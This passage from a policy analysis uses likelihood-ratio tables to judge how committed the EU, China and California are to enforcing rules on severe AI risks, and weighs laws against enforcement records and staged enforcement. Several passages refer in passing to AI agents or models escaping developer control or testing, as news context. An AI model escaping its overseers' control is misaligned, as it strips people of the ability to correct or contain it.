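| EU: no formal proceedings after four months | 85% | 95% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| China: guidance on severe risk but no binding duty | 50% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.5 to 1 |
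| China: no known order on severe risk | 88% | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 |
| California: SB 53 | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 1.2 to 2 |
| California: lawsuit | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 1.7 to 4 |

Each ratio takes the entries above it for the same government as given, so the ratios can be multiplied. The products are 4.0 for the EU, 0.63 for China and 3.5 for California. California has no ratio for staff because press reports of a new unit provide too little evidence for one. The EU's inaction lowers its product only slightly because the companies' replies arrived only on 24 November.

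From even odds, the middle values give the first row below. The other rows change one thing at a time, or everything at once.

| Assumptions | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle values | 80% | 39% | 78% |
| The law alone | 62% | 41% | 58% |
| Acts and inaction alone | 56% | 47% | 71% |
| Stronger public pressure after the scandal | 78% | 39% | 70% |
| EU specialists hired mainly for other purposes | 72% | 39% | 78% |
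| Every ratio at its low end | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| Every ratio at its high end | 90% | 50% | 89% |
| Middle values, starting from 10% | 31% | 7% | 28% |

China comes last in every row. If the observer starts from the same estimate for all three, even the most generous reading of China (50%) is below the harshest readings of the EU (63%) and California (67%). An observer who started at 75% for China would still end at 65%.

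The EU ranks slightly ahead of California on the middle values but behind it on the low ones, so the order of the two depends on which values are used. Judged only on their laws, the two would be close together. Judged only on what their regulators did, California would be well ahead. Much of the EU's estimate comes from the people it hired before it could use its powers. Without that entry, the estimate would be 67%.

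China's low estimate is also less settled than its rank suggests, because it comes from missing evidence rather than from acts that only an uncommitted government would take. If a public order made a Chinese developer delay a model over weapons or cyberattacks, the earlier ratio of 7.5 would replace the 0.9 for inaction and raise the estimate to 84%, which is higher than either of the other two today.

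The estimate for the EU could jump in a similar way. If the Commission opens the proceedings that Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* predicts, the ratio rises from 0.9 to about 3.3 and the estimate to about 94%. That would probably be too high, because the same scandal would have prompted both the proceedings and the questions. Halving the new ratio to correct for this gives 88%.

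An observer should not apply California's 78% to the federal government.

### When the law should count for more

Some analysts of Chinese AI policy infer the government's aims from its rules. Sheehan wrote his 2023 study partly to explain what the rules reveal about China's AI priorities. Zhang supports this approach with the legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea that a law has "expressive" power apart from any sanction, because it shows people what the state expects and helps them coordinate. An observer who waited for fines would have missed the pro-growth message that she finds in China's generative AI rules.

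A law can also change what companies do before regulators bring any case. ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew human-like chatbots when new rules took effect, and a record of penalties would not show this. To credit the law, an observer needs evidence that companies changed their conduct around the date the duty began, for example by withdrawing a product or adding a test.

The argument for relying on the law and the preparations for it is clearest when powers are new. Enforcement cases can also take a long time. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that would let six kinds of investigative step restart the time limit for a fine. A company that the office questions under one Commission could then be fined under another.

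Courts and private parties may also do some of the regulator's work. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) notes that people and organisations can complain to the authorities about banned "nudification" systems or go to court themselves. If victims win such cases, legislators deserve the credit for giving them the right to sue, and a regulator with few cases of its own may have had less left to do. This matters less for severe risks, because private lawsuits are a weak tool against them.

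Secret and selective enforcement records are weak evidence because the regulator decides what outsiders see. The CAC publishes batches of "typical" cases, and *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) reviews the batch of 15 September 2026. In one case, a property company in Chongqing had stored over 5,000 records of customers' faces for marketing. Officials gave it a warning and a fine under an article of the privacy law that HexCode had never seen applied in a published case. The CAC may have applied the article earlier and chosen not to publicise those cases. Enacted laws, by contrast, are public in full, and many countries also publish the drafts and votes.

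Regulators may see only part of what happened. If OpenAI withheld incidents from California, as the state alleges, California's record partly reflects what the company chose to disclose.

### When the record should count for more

Bit Wise makes the strongest argument for judging by implementation, finding that debate over China's generative AI rules had focused on their wording and the changes between drafts and neglected what officials did with them. When the rules took effect in 2023, Asia Times made the related point that readers who saw how much softer the final text was than the draft could wrongly conclude that China was relaxing its oversight. Both considered the text a poor guide, and later practice has supported that view.

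Regulators sometimes act before there is a specific law to apply. Zhang records that by February 2023 the Chinese authorities had barred Tencent and Ant Group from offering ChatGPT through their platforms. By the start of August, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple was removing more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Someone who looked only at enacted laws would have dated the start of China's control of chatbots too late.

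The same is true when a regulator's interpretation decides what a vague text means. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the AI Act would become applicable if a model escaped the test and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading narrows the law in one respect and broadens it in another, and a court may reject it. Until then, it is better evidence of how the Commission will behave than Article 2(8) is.

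Pledges aimed at foreigners most need to be checked against conduct. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines a safety pledge by Chinese AI developers, published in both English and Chinese. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had taken the pledge as evidence of "a surprising consensus" with foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. The China Media Project welcomes the search for common ground but warns that it must not hide how differently China views AI and its strategic importance. When China set up a national AI safety association in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment proposed a demanding test of whether top leaders would engage with frontier AI safety and whether concrete commitments would follow.

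Brian Tse, who founded the consultancy Concordia AI, makes the best-known case on the other side in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* He rejects the argument that Americans need not care about AI safety because China does not. That conclusion would not follow even if China were indifferent, because a model that escapes its developer's control would be just as dangerous to Americans. An estimate of 39% is therefore a reason for verifying promises, not for abandoning safeguards at home. But the Chinese record on severe risks is still too thin to show that Tse is right about China's commitment.

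Recent actions should weigh more than old ones in a system where enforcement comes in waves. Zhang describes how China moved against its technology companies between 2020 and 2022 faster than American or European regulators could, then eased off as the economy slowed. An observer who relied on the 2021 record in 2023 would have expected much harsher treatment of AI companies than they received.

### Staged enforcement

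A government that knows foreigners read its enforcement record has a reason to shape the record for them. Campaign totals are the easiest part to stage, because platforms do most of the deleting and the regulator chooses the categories and the end date. China's state media already present these totals to readers abroad, and some translations make the enforcement sound stronger than others. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) says in English that regulators "addressed issues with" the products. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (Wang, 2026) tells German readers that the CAC had more than 14,000 products removed, although other accounts of the same campaign include warnings and penalties in the total.

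Democracies can also bring cases for show. The Commission sent its "nudification" requests on the first day of the ban, when press coverage was certain, using a law it had been able to enforce for years. An elected attorney general benefits from a lawsuit as soon as he announces it, whatever a judge later decides.

Staging weakens the evidence because it makes uncommitted governments more likely to act. If knowing that foreigners were counting enforcement actions raised the share of uncommitted governments that would have sued OpenAI from 20% to 35%, and left the share of committed ones at 50%, the likelihood ratio for California's lawsuit would drop from 2.5 to 1.4. The lawsuit would then raise a neutral observer's belief that California is committed from 50% to only 59%.

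A case that a well-funded company fights to judgment is hard to stage, since the company would have to join in the pretence and pay for it. A delay to the release of a favoured domestic model is also hard to stage, because customers and rivals notice it and the company loses sales. Specialists who stay for years are harder to fake than posts announced in a press release. The hardest entries to fake are those that the regulator never announced and that surface later in a company's accounts, a court file or a lawyer's recollection, because enforcement staged for show would be publicised. Deletion totals, small fines on foreign companies and announcements of investigations are the easiest to fake.

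By this standard, the Commission's August requests look fairly genuine, because it sent them too quietly to impress anyone abroad. However, a Commission afraid of Washington would have been just as quiet.

Observers can make staging harder by not relying on a fixed list of things to count. Governments can prepare for a published scorecard, but it is much harder to prepare for checks on randomly chosen old cases or interviews with companies the regulator never mentioned.
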